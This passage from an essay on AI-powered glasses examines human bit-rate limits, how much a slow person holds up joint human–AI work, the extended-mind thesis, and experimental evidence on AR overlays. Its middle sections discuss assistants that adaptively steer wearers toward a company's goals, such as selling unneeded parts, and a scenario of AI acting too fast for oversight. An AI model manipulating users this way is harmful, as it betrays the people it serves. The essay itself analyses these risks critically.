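The last number is so low because English is predictable. A reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit of new information, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys. Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Small differences in how hard or how long they press a key don't count, because they don't change the text. Most people type much more slowly. Zimmer (2024), in the New York Times, reports an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, which by the same calculation is a little over 4 bits a second.

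Slow fingers might seem to explain the result, but people are about as slow when they only have to look. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube with roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. That is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, before he had made a single move of the solution. Zheng and Meister collected other rates as well:

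| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more than the 10 bits a second that reach behaviour. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. The retina's output has a lower capacity, 100 million bits a second or less. Bostrom's figure is lower again, but still far above 10. Zheng and Meister use a round figure of a billion bits a second for the senses, which is about 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

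Ten is a rough figure too. The paper describes many of its estimates as reliable only to within a factor of two, and notes that its rate for speech is too high because it ignores some of the redundancy in language. For someone wearing AI glasses, the reading rate is probably more relevant than the typing rate, and it is three or four times higher. That difference is tiny compared with a factor of 100 million, but it would matter to anyone designing an overlay.

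Zheng and Meister expect people to lose any contest with machines. They foresee roads redesigned for vehicles that process thousands of bits a second, and say people would be wise to stay off those roads, as snails should stay off motorways. They write that machines will clearly excel at every human task "simply because" computing power doubles every two years. That reason is not enough, because more computing power makes a system faster at what it can already do, but a fast system can still give the wrong answer.

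### Whether a faster connection would help

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, has argued that people need a high-bandwidth connection to computers to be "symbiotic with AI", because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could just use a telephone. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for the sense that far more is going on in one's mind than one can express. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which makes it feel as though all of them were available at once.

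Musk's diagnosis has some support in *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a blog post about Bostrom's ideas. It argues that people compute far more than they can communicate, and so build up a backlog of unshared conclusions, whereas computers can share results about as fast as they produce them. A faster connection would help people share that backlog if it exists, but would help little if thinking itself is slow.

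The evidence mostly favours Zheng and Meister. The cube solver took in information no faster than people put it out, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, although a player who could examine many at once would have a huge advantage. Their method can't fully rule out a backlog, because it counts only information that eventually shows up in behaviour. They also admit that nobody knows why thought is so slow, so it is hard to be sure that no future implant could speed it up. The implants they cite were no faster than ordinary communication. One, from 2021, turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. Another, from 2023, decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed.

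Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He expected a "vastly higher bit rate" if those were included. He is surely right that a technician on a ladder does more than read a gauge, which helps explain why human bodies remain useful in a pump room. But good balance doesn't help the technician judge a diagnosis, and Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

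Another reply comes from Paradromics, which builds brain implants with high data rates and so has a commercial interest in the matter. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on the company's website, Angle defends such implants. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 joint groups with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. He also treats every combination as equally likely at every moment, which inflates the figure, because an arm that is down now will probably still be nearly down a tenth of a second later.

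Angle's main point, about experience, is more persuasive. In a game he invents, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A robot could make the throw after hearing the word "left", but the player would lose everything that makes the game fun. Few sighted people would swap their vision for a spoken description, and people who have lost movement may not want an AI to take over their limbs. This may justify a better implant for someone who is blind or paralysed, but it doesn't show that the implant would make anyone think faster. Angle accepts that behaviour runs at tens of bits a second.

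Despite the limit on thinking speed, devices can also help by selecting the right information. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that which ten bits get through can change at a moment's notice, as when a driver glances from the road to a mirror to the speedometer. An arrow on the right valve can save a technician a minute of looking at the wrong ones, even though it doesn't make the technician think faster. For blind people, Zheng and Meister recommend having a computer pick out the people and objects in a scene and describe them aloud, which they consider more practical than sending raw images to an implant in the eye. The listener still has to divide their attention between the description and everything else, including a friend's conversation.

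### A speed limit on joint work

How much a person holds up joint work also depends on how much of the work needs a person. Let *h* be the human share of a task, measured by the time it takes when a person does everything, and suppose that a machine does the rest *k* times faster. If the whole task used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes *h* and the machine's part now takes (1 − *h*)/*k*. The speed-up is therefore

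1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program can gain from extra processors.

Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to plan a year's maintenance for a plant's pumps, and spends two of those hours on decisions that the employer wants a person to make, so *h* is 0.2. An AI that is ten times faster cuts the other eight hours to 48 minutes, so the job takes 2 hours 48 minutes, a speed-up of about 3.6. An AI that is 100 times faster cuts the job to about 2 hours 5 minutes, a speed-up of 4.8. However fast the AI becomes, the job will never take less than two hours, and the speed-up will never exceed 5.

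If the AI could make the engineer's decisions as quickly as it does the rest of the work, it would finish the whole plan in an hour at *k* = 10 and in six minutes at *k* = 100. The engineer and AI together take 2.8 times as long as the AI alone in the first case and almost 21 times in the second. As the AI gets faster, the pair also speeds up but falls further behind the AI alone. Bostrom imagined a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one. A dropped teacup would seem to it to take hours to reach the carpet. He thought such a mind might deal mainly with other minds that run at its speed.

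The engineer can spend less time waiting by reviewing one plan while the AI drafts another, but can still approve only five plans in the ten hours that one used to take. Glasses might help the engineer decide twice as fast. That would be a valuable improvement, but it would raise the maximum speed-up from 5 to 10 rather than remove the limit.

The limit goes away only if the human share, *h*, shrinks as the AI gets faster. For the pair to take no more than twice as long as the AI alone, *h* can be at most 1/(*k* − 1). At *k* = 100, that is about 1 per cent, or six minutes of the original ten hours. At *k* = 1,000, it is 36 seconds.

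The comparison with an AI working alone makes sense only if the AI can also do the person's share acceptably. The technician does not slow down the clearing of a strainer if no machine on site can open it. The formula also measures only time, and an employer may have good reasons to keep the engineer's two hours even when an AI could save them, for instance because the engineer catches mistakes that would cost more than the delay.

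### Steering with a few bits

Thirty-six seconds could be enough time to steer a machine, because steering needs very little information. Choosing among 1,024 maintenance plans takes 10 bits, or one second at Zheng and Meister's rate. In 36 seconds, a person could in principle pick one option from 2³⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ashby's householder made a one-bit choice between two plumbers, and the search through the telephone directory followed from it. Zheng and Meister make much the same point about exoskeletons, the powered frames that help paralysed people move. If the machine predicts what its user is likely to want, a few spoken words will be enough to control it. Their low estimate of human speed is therefore also a reason to think that a person could direct a much faster machine.

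But the bits measure the outcome of a choice, not the work that goes into it. In the lamp experiment, people saw one of two to ten lamps light up and pressed the matching key. They managed about 5 bits a second because they had nothing to work out, whereas an engineer choosing a maintenance plan has to know what the plans are and which is best.

Suppose each plan fits on a line as short as "Low inlet pressure: check strainer", which has 34 characters. The 1,024 plans would then total 34,816 characters. Reading them would take 13 to 21 minutes at the speeds Zheng and Meister give, 28 to 45 characters a second. If the engineer also spends five seconds judging each plan, that adds 85 minutes, and the one-second choice takes more than an hour and a half. Real maintenance plans don't fit on one line, and few people could judge one in five seconds.

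A better menu is much faster. Ten questions with two possible answers each can also lead to any of the 1,024 plans, and the engineer reads only 20 lines, which takes about two minutes with the same allowances for reading and judging. But each answer to the first question stands for 512 plans that the engineer hasn't read, and whoever or whatever wrote the menu decided how to describe them. A shortlist has the same drawback, because an AI that narrows the 1,024 plans to four has done eight of the ten bits of selecting and left the engineer two.

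The engineer could give an instruction instead of choosing from a list. "Never stop both cooling pumps in the same week" takes a few seconds to say and rules out a vast number of plans without anyone reading them. Licklider had this sort of steering in mind when he gave people the job of setting goals. It works well when the engineer knows beforehand what matters and can check the result quickly, as with the pumps, where a glance at the calendar will show whether the two stops overlap. But if the plan has a fault that nobody thought to forbid, the engineer will find it only by reading the plan.

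So the reply succeeds for tasks with clear goals and results that are easy to check. For other tasks, the person can steer quickly or understand the options, but doing both gets harder as the machine produces options faster.

### What the speed argument rules out

"Comparable to machines" can mean three things, and this argument most weakens the claim that amplified humans could improve at the same rate. If a person always does a fixed share of the work, and an AI could do that share too, the pair's speed levels off while the speed of an AI working alone keeps rising. The wearer can avoid this only by handing over more and more of the work. This conclusion assumes that machines will keep getting faster or better, which no formula can establish.

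A person wearing AI glasses can still match a machine when speed doesn't affect the result, as with the blocked strainer, and a slow partner can still notice that the AI has the wrong pump. But in high-speed trading or missile defence, a correct answer that comes a second late may be worthless, and a display can't remove that delay. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which a hostile AI has already won by the time a person finishes thinking "I should do something". His scenario relies on the AI first acquiring technology that nobody has built, but a much less powerful system could also act too fast for anyone to stop it.

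A slow person can still have the final say over a fast machine, but their speed limits how often they can use that authority well. Someone who spends two minutes on each decision can examine 240 in an eight-hour day. If an AI system makes 24,000 decisions in the same day, the person can examine 1 per cent of them. Somebody has to choose which 240, and a busy wearer will be tempted to leave that choice to the AI as well.

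## The case that the glasses act on the wearer

A wearer who lets the AI choose which decisions to review also lets it influence what they notice, and so what they do. Some critics accept that AI glasses make people more capable, but object that the added intelligence isn't simply the wearer's own, because it comes from a company that has its own goals and can change it at any time.

### From a tool to a prosthetic

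Rosenberg (2026) argued in an essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that AI is "not merely a tool we use, but a prosthetic we wear". A tool, such as the bicycle to which Steve Jobs compared the personal computer, amplifies human effort and leaves the user in control. A prosthetic in Rosenberg's sense also takes input from its user, but its output changes what the user does next, so the two work as a single system. With such a device, he writes, nobody knows whether the user, the AI agent, the company that deployed the agent, or a mixture of them is in control.

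"Prosthetic" is an odd word for this, since the owner of a good artificial leg controls it. Mann had used the same idea as praise, and his humanistic intelligence also depends on a feedback loop between person and computer. Rosenberg fears much the same arrangement Mann hoped for, so the loop alone can't be the problem.

Rosenberg compares the glasses to a thermostat system. Someone sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat switches the heater on or off until the room reaches that temperature. He points out that with AI glasses, the wearer can take the place of the room. Someone sets an objective for the wearer's behaviour, cameras and microphones pick up how the wearer reacts, and the AI adjusts its words or images and tries again.

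Suppose the assistant's objective is to get the technician to buy a new strainer rather than clean the old one. The assistant mentions the strainer's age, and the technician shrugs. It mentions the hours lost to the last blockage, and the technician looks at the part number. It then offers to place the order. Everything it says might be true, but it matters who set the objective, since the same conversation would be a service if the technician had asked for help to stop patching worn parts. Rosenberg partly agrees, because the limits he proposes would allow some influence that the user has explicitly requested.

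Many ordinary tools, such as alarm clocks, change what their owners do, but an alarm clock doesn't adjust its message when its owner stays in bed. Rosenberg's model explains how an adaptive loop could steer someone, but it doesn't estimate how much it would influence people.

### How Rosenberg holds both views

Rosenberg does not oppose the technology. He predicts that "anyone not wearing AI-powered AR eyewear will be at a cognitive disadvantage", and Zuckerberg told Meta's investors almost exactly the same thing. In an earlier article, Rosenberg contrasted tools with abilities rather than with prosthetics, and expected AI agents to give people "superpowers".

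The two views are compatible because one compares people who have the glasses with people who don't, and the other compares the wearer's interests with those of whoever controls the glasses. A technician who goes from 70 correct diagnoses in a hundred to 85 is better at the job, even if the glasses also steer ten customers towards a part they don't need. The prediction makes the warning more serious. People could stop using a manipulative assistant if doing so didn't put them at a disadvantage, but once their colleagues all wear the glasses, they may put up with a good deal of steering to avoid falling behind.

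Rosenberg worries even about AI that is helpful and benevolent. In VentureBeat's *What happens the day after superintelligence*, he describes a man who sees a coworker approaching and can't remember his name. The man's AI assistant detects his hesitation, whispers the name and suggests asking about the coworker's wife, who recently had surgery. The coworker is touched, and asks about the man's promotion, probably on the advice of his own AI. Both men are kinder than they would have been alone, but neither can tell how much of the kindness came from the other man rather than his AI. Rosenberg thinks such unprompted advice could solve people's problems before they have had a chance to think, and he sees only a "fine line" between augmenting abilities and replacing them.

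Meta presents something similar as the goal. Its *Contextual AI & the Future of Human Connection* reports a 2025 talk by Michael Abrash, the chief scientist of Reality Labs, about a feature that makes a companion's voice easier to hear in a noisy place. In the simple version, the wearer turns it on. Abrash prefers a version in which the AI turns it on unprompted and amplifies the voice of any friend who joins in, without the wearer consciously noticing. He called this "the full and proper augmentation of my audio perception".

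Healthy hearing also picks out voices without a deliberate decision, so the lack of awareness isn't sinister in itself. But wearers can't object to something they never noticed, such as the glasses leaving a stranger's warning quiet. This is one reason Mann wanted the computer's workings to stay visible.

### Otto's notebook

One reply to Rosenberg is that he draws the boundary of the person in the wrong place. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that things outside the skull can be literal parts of a mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about three-tenths of a second, including the time to select the button. They then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the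 button does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude the button's. The button's location outside the head can't settle the question, because whether thinking can extend outside the head is what is in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as a memory guides Inga's. A twin of Otto with an identical brain,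 but a notebook that wrongly says 51st Street, would walk to 51st Street, so on this view the twins have different beliefs even though nothing in their heads is different.

Four features of the case make the notebook count:

- It is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
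- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers say it is arguable whether the last of these is required, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They treat the other three as crucial.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, a device can be part of its wearer, and "acting on the wearer" may be the wrong description of what it does, just as it would be odd to say that Inga's memory acts on Inga. This can be true even of a device that shows its information on a display. The cyborg in *The Terminator* sees his memories as text in his field of view, and they think this makes little difference to whether the memories count as his beliefs. Even a helper with a mind of its own can be part of the person it helps. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might do for the other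 what the notebook does for Otto.

Clark has since applied the idea to AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he said that outside information, if properly integrated with what the biological brain knows, "counts as part of your extended mind". He expected people to get used to this as they extend their minds with more personalised AI. According to New Scientist, he sees extending the mind this way as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people become vulnerable if the online services fail. Rosenberg worries instead about what the assistant does while it is working.

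### Objections to the thesis

Some people hold that real thinking must be portable, meaning that a person can bring it to any task in any place. Clark and Chalmers reply that the test should be reliability, and that brains also stop working normally during sleep or after too much drink. Their reply seems right, though reliability is a demanding standard for glasses with a small battery.

A harder objection is that a cause of thinking need not be part of it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of "embedded" cognition reject the claim that parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. Clark and Chalmers observe that taking away Otto's notebook would reduce his competence, just as removing part of his brain would. But knocking down the nearest phone mast would also reduce the competence of a technician with AI glasses, and few people would call the mast part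 of anyone's mind. Biempica (2026) finds in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* that researchers have struggled to separate components of thinking from such background conditions.

Other critics object that ink on paper means something only because people read it, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Gertler, a philosopher who has criticised the thesis, separates the claim about processing from the claim about beliefs and considers the second more contentious. With this distinction, the technician can accept that AI glasses do some of the processing without claiming to believe, in advance, every answer they might give. Clark and Chalmers themselves thought the Internet would probably fail their conditions for most people.

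The thesis may also apply to systems with a machine at the centre. Its supporters usually put a human there, but Smart's *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017) challenges this with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which people extend the machine. A technician who points a camera where the AI directs, reads out a gauge and turns valves on request fits that description rather well. Showing that a person and a device form one system therefore doesn't show that the person is in charge of it.

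### A notebook, a navigation app and an assistant

Otto's notebook is almost always at hand. A navigation app comes close for a courier who follows it all day, but not for someone who opens it twice a year in a strange city. An AI assistant is at hand only while the glasses are on, charged and connected. The philosopher Paul Smart argues in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* (2021) that this matters less than it seems, because the wearer can reach the same online information through a phone. But a company can change the assistant by updating its model remotely, without any change to the glasses. The technician may then ask the same question on Monday and Tuesday and get different answers, whereas the 53rd Street address in Otto's notebook does not change.

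All three are easy to consult. Otto has to find the page, while the app shows the next turn without being asked. Smart timed HoloArt, an experimental HoloLens app that names the painting in front of the wearer, at about six seconds on average. He suspected that if it took much longer, observers would no longer credit someone with knowing the answer. An assistant that volunteers advice is even easier to use, but its wearer, unlike Otto with his notebook, no longer decides when to consult it.

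HoloArt also shows why automatic trust is a problem. The app sends a photograph to an online image-recognition service and checks the result against a database drawn from Wikipedia. In a test on 15 paintings, it attributed Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* to Francesco Hayez, who painted a different picture with that title. The app displays a copy of the painting it has identified so that users can compare it with the one on the wall and catch such mistakes. Comparing them makes the identifications more reliable, but someone who checks every answer doesn't seem to endorse it automatically, as Otto does.

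Smart replies that a user who accepts whatever passes the check is like an Otto who ignores the crossed-out entries in his notebook and believes the rest. He also cites the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who argues that people don't automatically believe everything they recall. Smart adds that after a long run of correct answers, users may stop checking and turn the picture off. Drivers do much the same when they follow a navigation app around an unfamiliar town. The technician may come to trust an assistant in the same way, but has no copy of the right diagnosis to compare with the pump.

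The three differ most clearly in whether the user endorsed the information beforehand. Otto accepted every entry before he wrote it down. The driver chose the destination and perhaps saved a home address, but has never approved the map or the method of choosing a route. The assistant composes most of its answers on the spot, so the wearer can't have endorsed them in advance. At best, the wearer has endorsed the assistant as a source, and an update replaces that source. Generative AI can also supply part of what a person was going to say or draw. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) treats this as an in-between case, related to both intention and extension. The paper considers unequal power and the loss of creative ability among the risks.

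A paper notebook therefore meets all four conditions, and a heavily used navigation app meets the three that Clark and Chalmers insist on. The assistant could meet those three for a devoted wearer if "constant" refers to the service rather than the model behind it.

### Whether trust makes the wearer vulnerable

As long as only Otto writes in his notebook, trusting it exposes him to his own mistakes but not to manipulation by others. Trust becomes dangerous when someone else can change what he trusts without his noticing and has a reason to do so. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. Remote updates to an assistant routinely do the equivalent of rewriting the notebook, and users often welcome them because they correct faults.

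Occasional checks give some protection. Suppose an assistant has been right 95 per cent of the time, and an update that improves it elsewhere lowers this to 80 per cent for one make of pump. A technician who checks ten diagnoses at random on those pumps has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the chance was already 40 per cent before the update (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so a single error is only weak evidence that the assistant has got worse. Checks for accuracy would also miss the assistant that is selling strainers, because a new strainer does fix the pump.

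Scepticism is not a complete defence either, because the loop Rosenberg describes can work on someone who argues back. Each objection helps the AI choose what to try next. Trust makes persuasion easier and might make it unnecessary, since he expects many people to defer blindly once assistants are plainly smarter than they are in nearly every way.

So automatic trust accounts for much of the vulnerability, but only when someone other than the wearer controls the assistant. Otto is protected by the fourth condition, earlier endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers are most willing to give up. If they keep it, most of what the assistant produces stays outside the wearer's mind, but if they drop it, the assistant may count as part of the wearer, including any changes its maker has recently made.

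### What would make a blurred line remove the conflict

Dmello wrote in The Conversation that IA blurs the distinction between people and AI and, with it, the possibility of conflict, though he didn't quite claim that conflict would disappear. It could disappear only if the wearer and the AI shared goals as well as tasks. Otto's notebook has no goals, so making it part of his mind creates no conflict. But Clark and Chalmers's interdependent couple could share a memory and still argue about money. Even a complete merger might not end conflict, because one person can want both to quit smoking and to have a cigarette.

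The goals would also have to stay shared after every update, so the wearer, or someone who reliably acts for the wearer, would have to control what changes. No dangerous AI could be allowed to run without a wearer. Even then, two amplified people could be enemies, each with a powerful assistant.

Dmello was thinking of a conflict with the AI itself. In VentureBeat's *Why generative AI is more dangerous than you think*, Rosenberg calls machines with a "will of their own" a real long-term risk but not the most urgent one. A wearer can be in conflict with the company behind the glasses even if the AI has no goals of its own, and blurring the line makes that conflict harder to notice. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the glasses are part of the wearer's mind, a company that secretly alters them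 for its own benefit is doing something worse than misleading a customer.

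## What controlled experiments show about overlays and performance

People who are hopeful about AI glasses and people who worry about them both assume that an overlay can change what its wearer does. Researchers have tested this since the early 1990s, usually by giving people a manual task with a known correct procedure, letting them use an overlay for some or all of it, and recording how long they take and how many mistakes they make. In most of these experiments, people worked faster or made fewer mistakes with the overlay. How much they gained depended on what the overlay replaced and how well they already knew the job.

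### The early experiments

Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, modeled virtual fixtures on the ruler, which helps a person draw a line faster and straighter and hardly need to watch the pencil. The fixtures were surfaces that existed only in software, meant to give similar help to people operating robots from a distance. A surgeon operating through a robot might run the scalpel along a groove in an imaginary sheet of glass, which could pass through the patient's body and stop the blade from going too deep.

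In his more modest experiment, each operator wore an exoskeleton, a mechanical frame over the upper body that moved a robot arm and could push back against the operator's own arm. Watching through a video link, the operator moved a peg from one hole to another as fast as possible. When the operator's hand met a virtual fixture, the frame resisted as if the hand had touched a wall. Some fixtures also made a sound, but all were invisible. Eight people took part, and each made 144 practice moves first. Only six of them tried some of the fixtures.

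| What the operator felt or heard | Mean time without it | Mean time with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surface that kept the hand in line with the holes | 1,622 ms | 1,344 ms | 17% |
| The same surface, plus another that narrowed towards the target | 1,622 ms | 1,049 ms | 35% |
| A surface for the idle left hand to rest on | 1,272 ms | 1,078 ms | 15% |
| Two funnels, plus a springy surface that sounded a tone when pressed | 1,541 ms | 915 ms | 41% |

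The best result in Rosenberg's summary, an improvement of up to 70 per cent, is an increase in rate, not a reduction in time. Under Fitts' law, a standard model of human movement, each move has a difficulty in bits that rises with the distance and the tightness of the fit. Dividing the difficulty by the time gives the rate, which the best fixture raised from 2.76 to 4.69 bits a second. His report also gives a 52.5 per cent reduction in time, calculated by dividing each saving by the midpoint of the two times instead of by the original time.

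The first row of the table is the most surprising. Software already stopped the robot arm from moving out of line with the holes, so the operator's hand could stray without affecting the peg. The operators knew this, but they still worked faster when a surface kept their hands in line. Rosenberg concluded that even after all that practice, they had been putting effort into controlling a direction that didn't matter. So an overlay can help by giving people less to think about, even if it gives them no new information.

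Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025), in *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*, summarise several experiments with head-worn displays for assembly and repair. In 1999, Baird and Barfield had 15 people assemble a computer motherboard, and those with head-worn displays were almost 50 per cent faster than those with paper instructions. In 2011, Henderson and Feiner tested a headset on 18 tasks that military mechanics carry out. With it, the mechanics found the right place to work sooner and moved their heads less, but the study had only six participants, spread over three conditions.

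The best-known early result comes from *Experimental evaluation of augmented reality in object assembly task* (Tang, Owen and colleagues, 2002), which compared 3D instructions displayed directly on the workspace with traditional media. The overlay reduced the error rate by 82 per cent, particularly for cumulative errors, where one misplaced part causes later parts to go wrong. The reduction may be so large partly because preventing the first mistake also prevents the later ones. In a related paper, *Comparative effectiveness of augmented reality in object assembly*, Tang, Owen and colleagues observed that despite much speculation about AR, there had been very few experiments on whether it worked.

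### Recent trials of manual work

*Real-time Noise-Resilient Augmented Reality for Sustainable Industrial Maintenance in Industry 5.0* reports the trial closest to the technician's job, in which 20 people with no mechanical experience replaced the mechanical seal on a real water pump. AR guidance reduced the time by 30 per cent, errors by about 51 per cent, and scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, by 55 per cent. The system recognised speech on the device, without a network, and adjusted to noise between 50 and 90 decibels, so it dealt with two of the problems with using AI glasses in a pump room. But the participants knew from the start that the seal needed replacing, so the trial didn't test diagnosis.

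*Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) reports a similar gain on an even more routine job, tightening a set of bolts. With the conventional method, people took 623 seconds on average, and 23 of them made a mistake. With an AR guide, they took 339 seconds and made no mistakes. They no longer had trouble finding each bolt or tightening the bolts in the right order. Participants rated the two methods about equally usable, at 73 and 74 out of 100. The AR method also included a wrench connected to the system, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the display.

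Knowing where to look also saved time in *Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection* (2026), where people checked the steel bars that reinforce concrete. AR shortened the inspection by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect, and more than halved how far people walked and how far their hands moved. They went directly to the places where the bars did not comply with the rules instead of searching the whole structure. But if the display omits a fault, an inspector who no longer searches is less likely to find it.

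Most of these participants did not do the job for a living. *New workers or new tasks*, published in May 2026, describes a laboratory experiment with 34 professional naval maintenance workers, who completed 92 subtasks each, 3,128 in total. Every worker used both an AR headset and ordinary instructions on a desktop computer. They were faster with AR, especially if they were inexperienced or had just switched to a different type of task. The inexperienced workers also found the tasks easier with AR, while the experienced ones noticed no difference. This makes sense if the overlay mostly supplies knowledge that workers would otherwise gain from experience.

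The paper recommends AR for newcomers who will keep using it, and thorough training with written instructions for those who will later have to work unaided. The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because each worker had either AR or written instructions throughout.

Overlays seem to offer less of an advantage over a good screen than over paper. Gürerk and colleagues report that in 2022 Seeliger, Netland and Feuerriegel compared a HoloLens 2 with a tablet by having eight operators set up a machine. Times and error counts were similar with both devices, and the operators preferred the tablet on both workload and usefulness. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

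Gürerk and colleagues tested the effect of having instructions in front of one's eyes instead of in one's hand. At a training centre in Zaragoza, they asked 24 apprentices to repair a car windscreen damaged by a stone, and analysed the results of 23. One group read the instructions on a small head-worn display and the other read them on a smartphone. The comparison was especially fair because the wording was the same and the apps were almost identical. The display showed one step at a time in white text on black, and the wearer tapped it to move on. This was closer to the simple text that today's display glasses can show than to an arrow anchored to the windscreen.

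At first the display made no measurable difference to speed. Apprentices using it averaged 49.4 minutes, and those using phones averaged 47.9. Times varied so much within each group that the display could plausibly have made repairs anywhere from about four and a half minutes faster to seven and a half minutes slower. But an expert rated the display group's repairs as better.

Four weeks later, the same apprentices repaired another windscreen with the same devices. Both groups were faster, but the display group now took 34.9 minutes and the phone group 40.1. The difference in quality had disappeared. One explanation is that the display group had to learn a new device as well as a new repair in the first session, which would mean that a single session underestimates what glasses can do. The later result comes from only 11 people with displays and 12 with phones, so somebody should repeat the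 experiment before an employer relies on it. The result also doesn't show which group had learned more about windscreens, because both still had their instructions.

### Evidence from reviews

*Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) finds the evidence strongest for assembly and maintenance, where several controlled studies and systematic reviews all found that people work faster and make fewer errors with AR than with instructions on paper or a screen. For training, it cites meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, that found an overall benefit of about 0.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained with AR would do better than about 73 per cent of people trained in other ways. The benefit varies considerably between studies.

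According to the same paper, AR safety training has a positive effect overall, but a meta-analysis found no statistically significant difference in how much knowledge people acquired. AR improves speed and confidence more reliably than it improves what people can explain afterwards. Greater confidence without greater knowledge could be a problem for someone who has to decide when to doubt what the glasses show.

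The benefits of AR don't always come from glasses. Belsito, Franciosi and Di Pasquale (2024), in *The Impact of Augmented Reality Devices on Operator Performance in Manufacturing Contexts*, reviewed published case studies and found that completion times fell with some AR devices, including projectors and monitors, but not with all of them. A projector can shine an arrow onto a workbench without anyone having to wear or charge anything, so an employer choosing glasses needs evidence that they work better than a projector.

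Surgeons have tested AR on real patients, which makes the results more relevant to practice but harder to interpret. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery* reviews 61 clinical studies published between 2018 and July 2025. AR navigation often reduced the radiation used during operations and sometimes made operations shorter. Accuracy differed substantially between studies, and limited accuracy was a common complaint, which is serious when an overlay shows a surgeon where to cut. The review rated most of the evidence as low or very low in certainty because of small samples, varied methods and a risk of bias.

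Evidence on particular operations is thinner still. *Augmented reality navigation systems vs. conventional techniques in acetabular cup positioning* (Mouselimis, Topalidou and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine studies that compared AR with conventional ways of placing the socket of an artificial hip. *Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* (El Ashry, El Ashry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still uncertain whether AR improves trainees' technical skill, since few studies address the question directly and those that do measure different things. Dmello's idea of a surgeon studying a projected operation before starting was reasonable in 2015, but it still lacks strong clinical support.

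### Adding a language model

In the pump, bolt and windscreen trials, the help followed a procedure already known to be right. A language model can write instructions on the spot for situations that no manual covers, but those instructions can be wrong. Researchers therefore need to test both whether the model's advice is good and whether people do better with it. Research on smart glasses is growing quickly, and 103 of the 163 papers in the survey by Gao and colleagues appeared in 2024 or later. But much of the work combining language models with AR has tested the model without testing the wearer.

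Qorbani, Paynabar and Moghaddam (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide*, used recordings of people doing AR-guided tasks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the questions that came up. One version of the assistant received little more than the type of task. Successive versions added a list of the steps, the step the person had reached, and the person's recent hand movements, such as "pick tool". No version received information from after the question was asked. The researchers scored the answers with text-similarity measures, another language model and human judges, and found that more context made the answers more accurate and relevant. The people in the recordings had already finished their tasks, so the experiment couldn't show whether the answers would have helped them.

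A test of advice for astronauts shows where such assistants may fail. Gallardo, Doudatcz and colleagues (2026), in *Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity*, gave a language model the procedures for a moonwalk, readings from the spacesuit and instructions for handling faults. They then scored its responses to 111 invented situations out of ten:

| Situation | Number of cases | Mean score |
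|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 12 | 10.0 |
| One fault | 38 | 8.15 |
| Several faults | 30 | 7.73 |
| Readings close to a safety limit | 20 | 5.24 |
| Vehicle faults | 11 | 3.96 |
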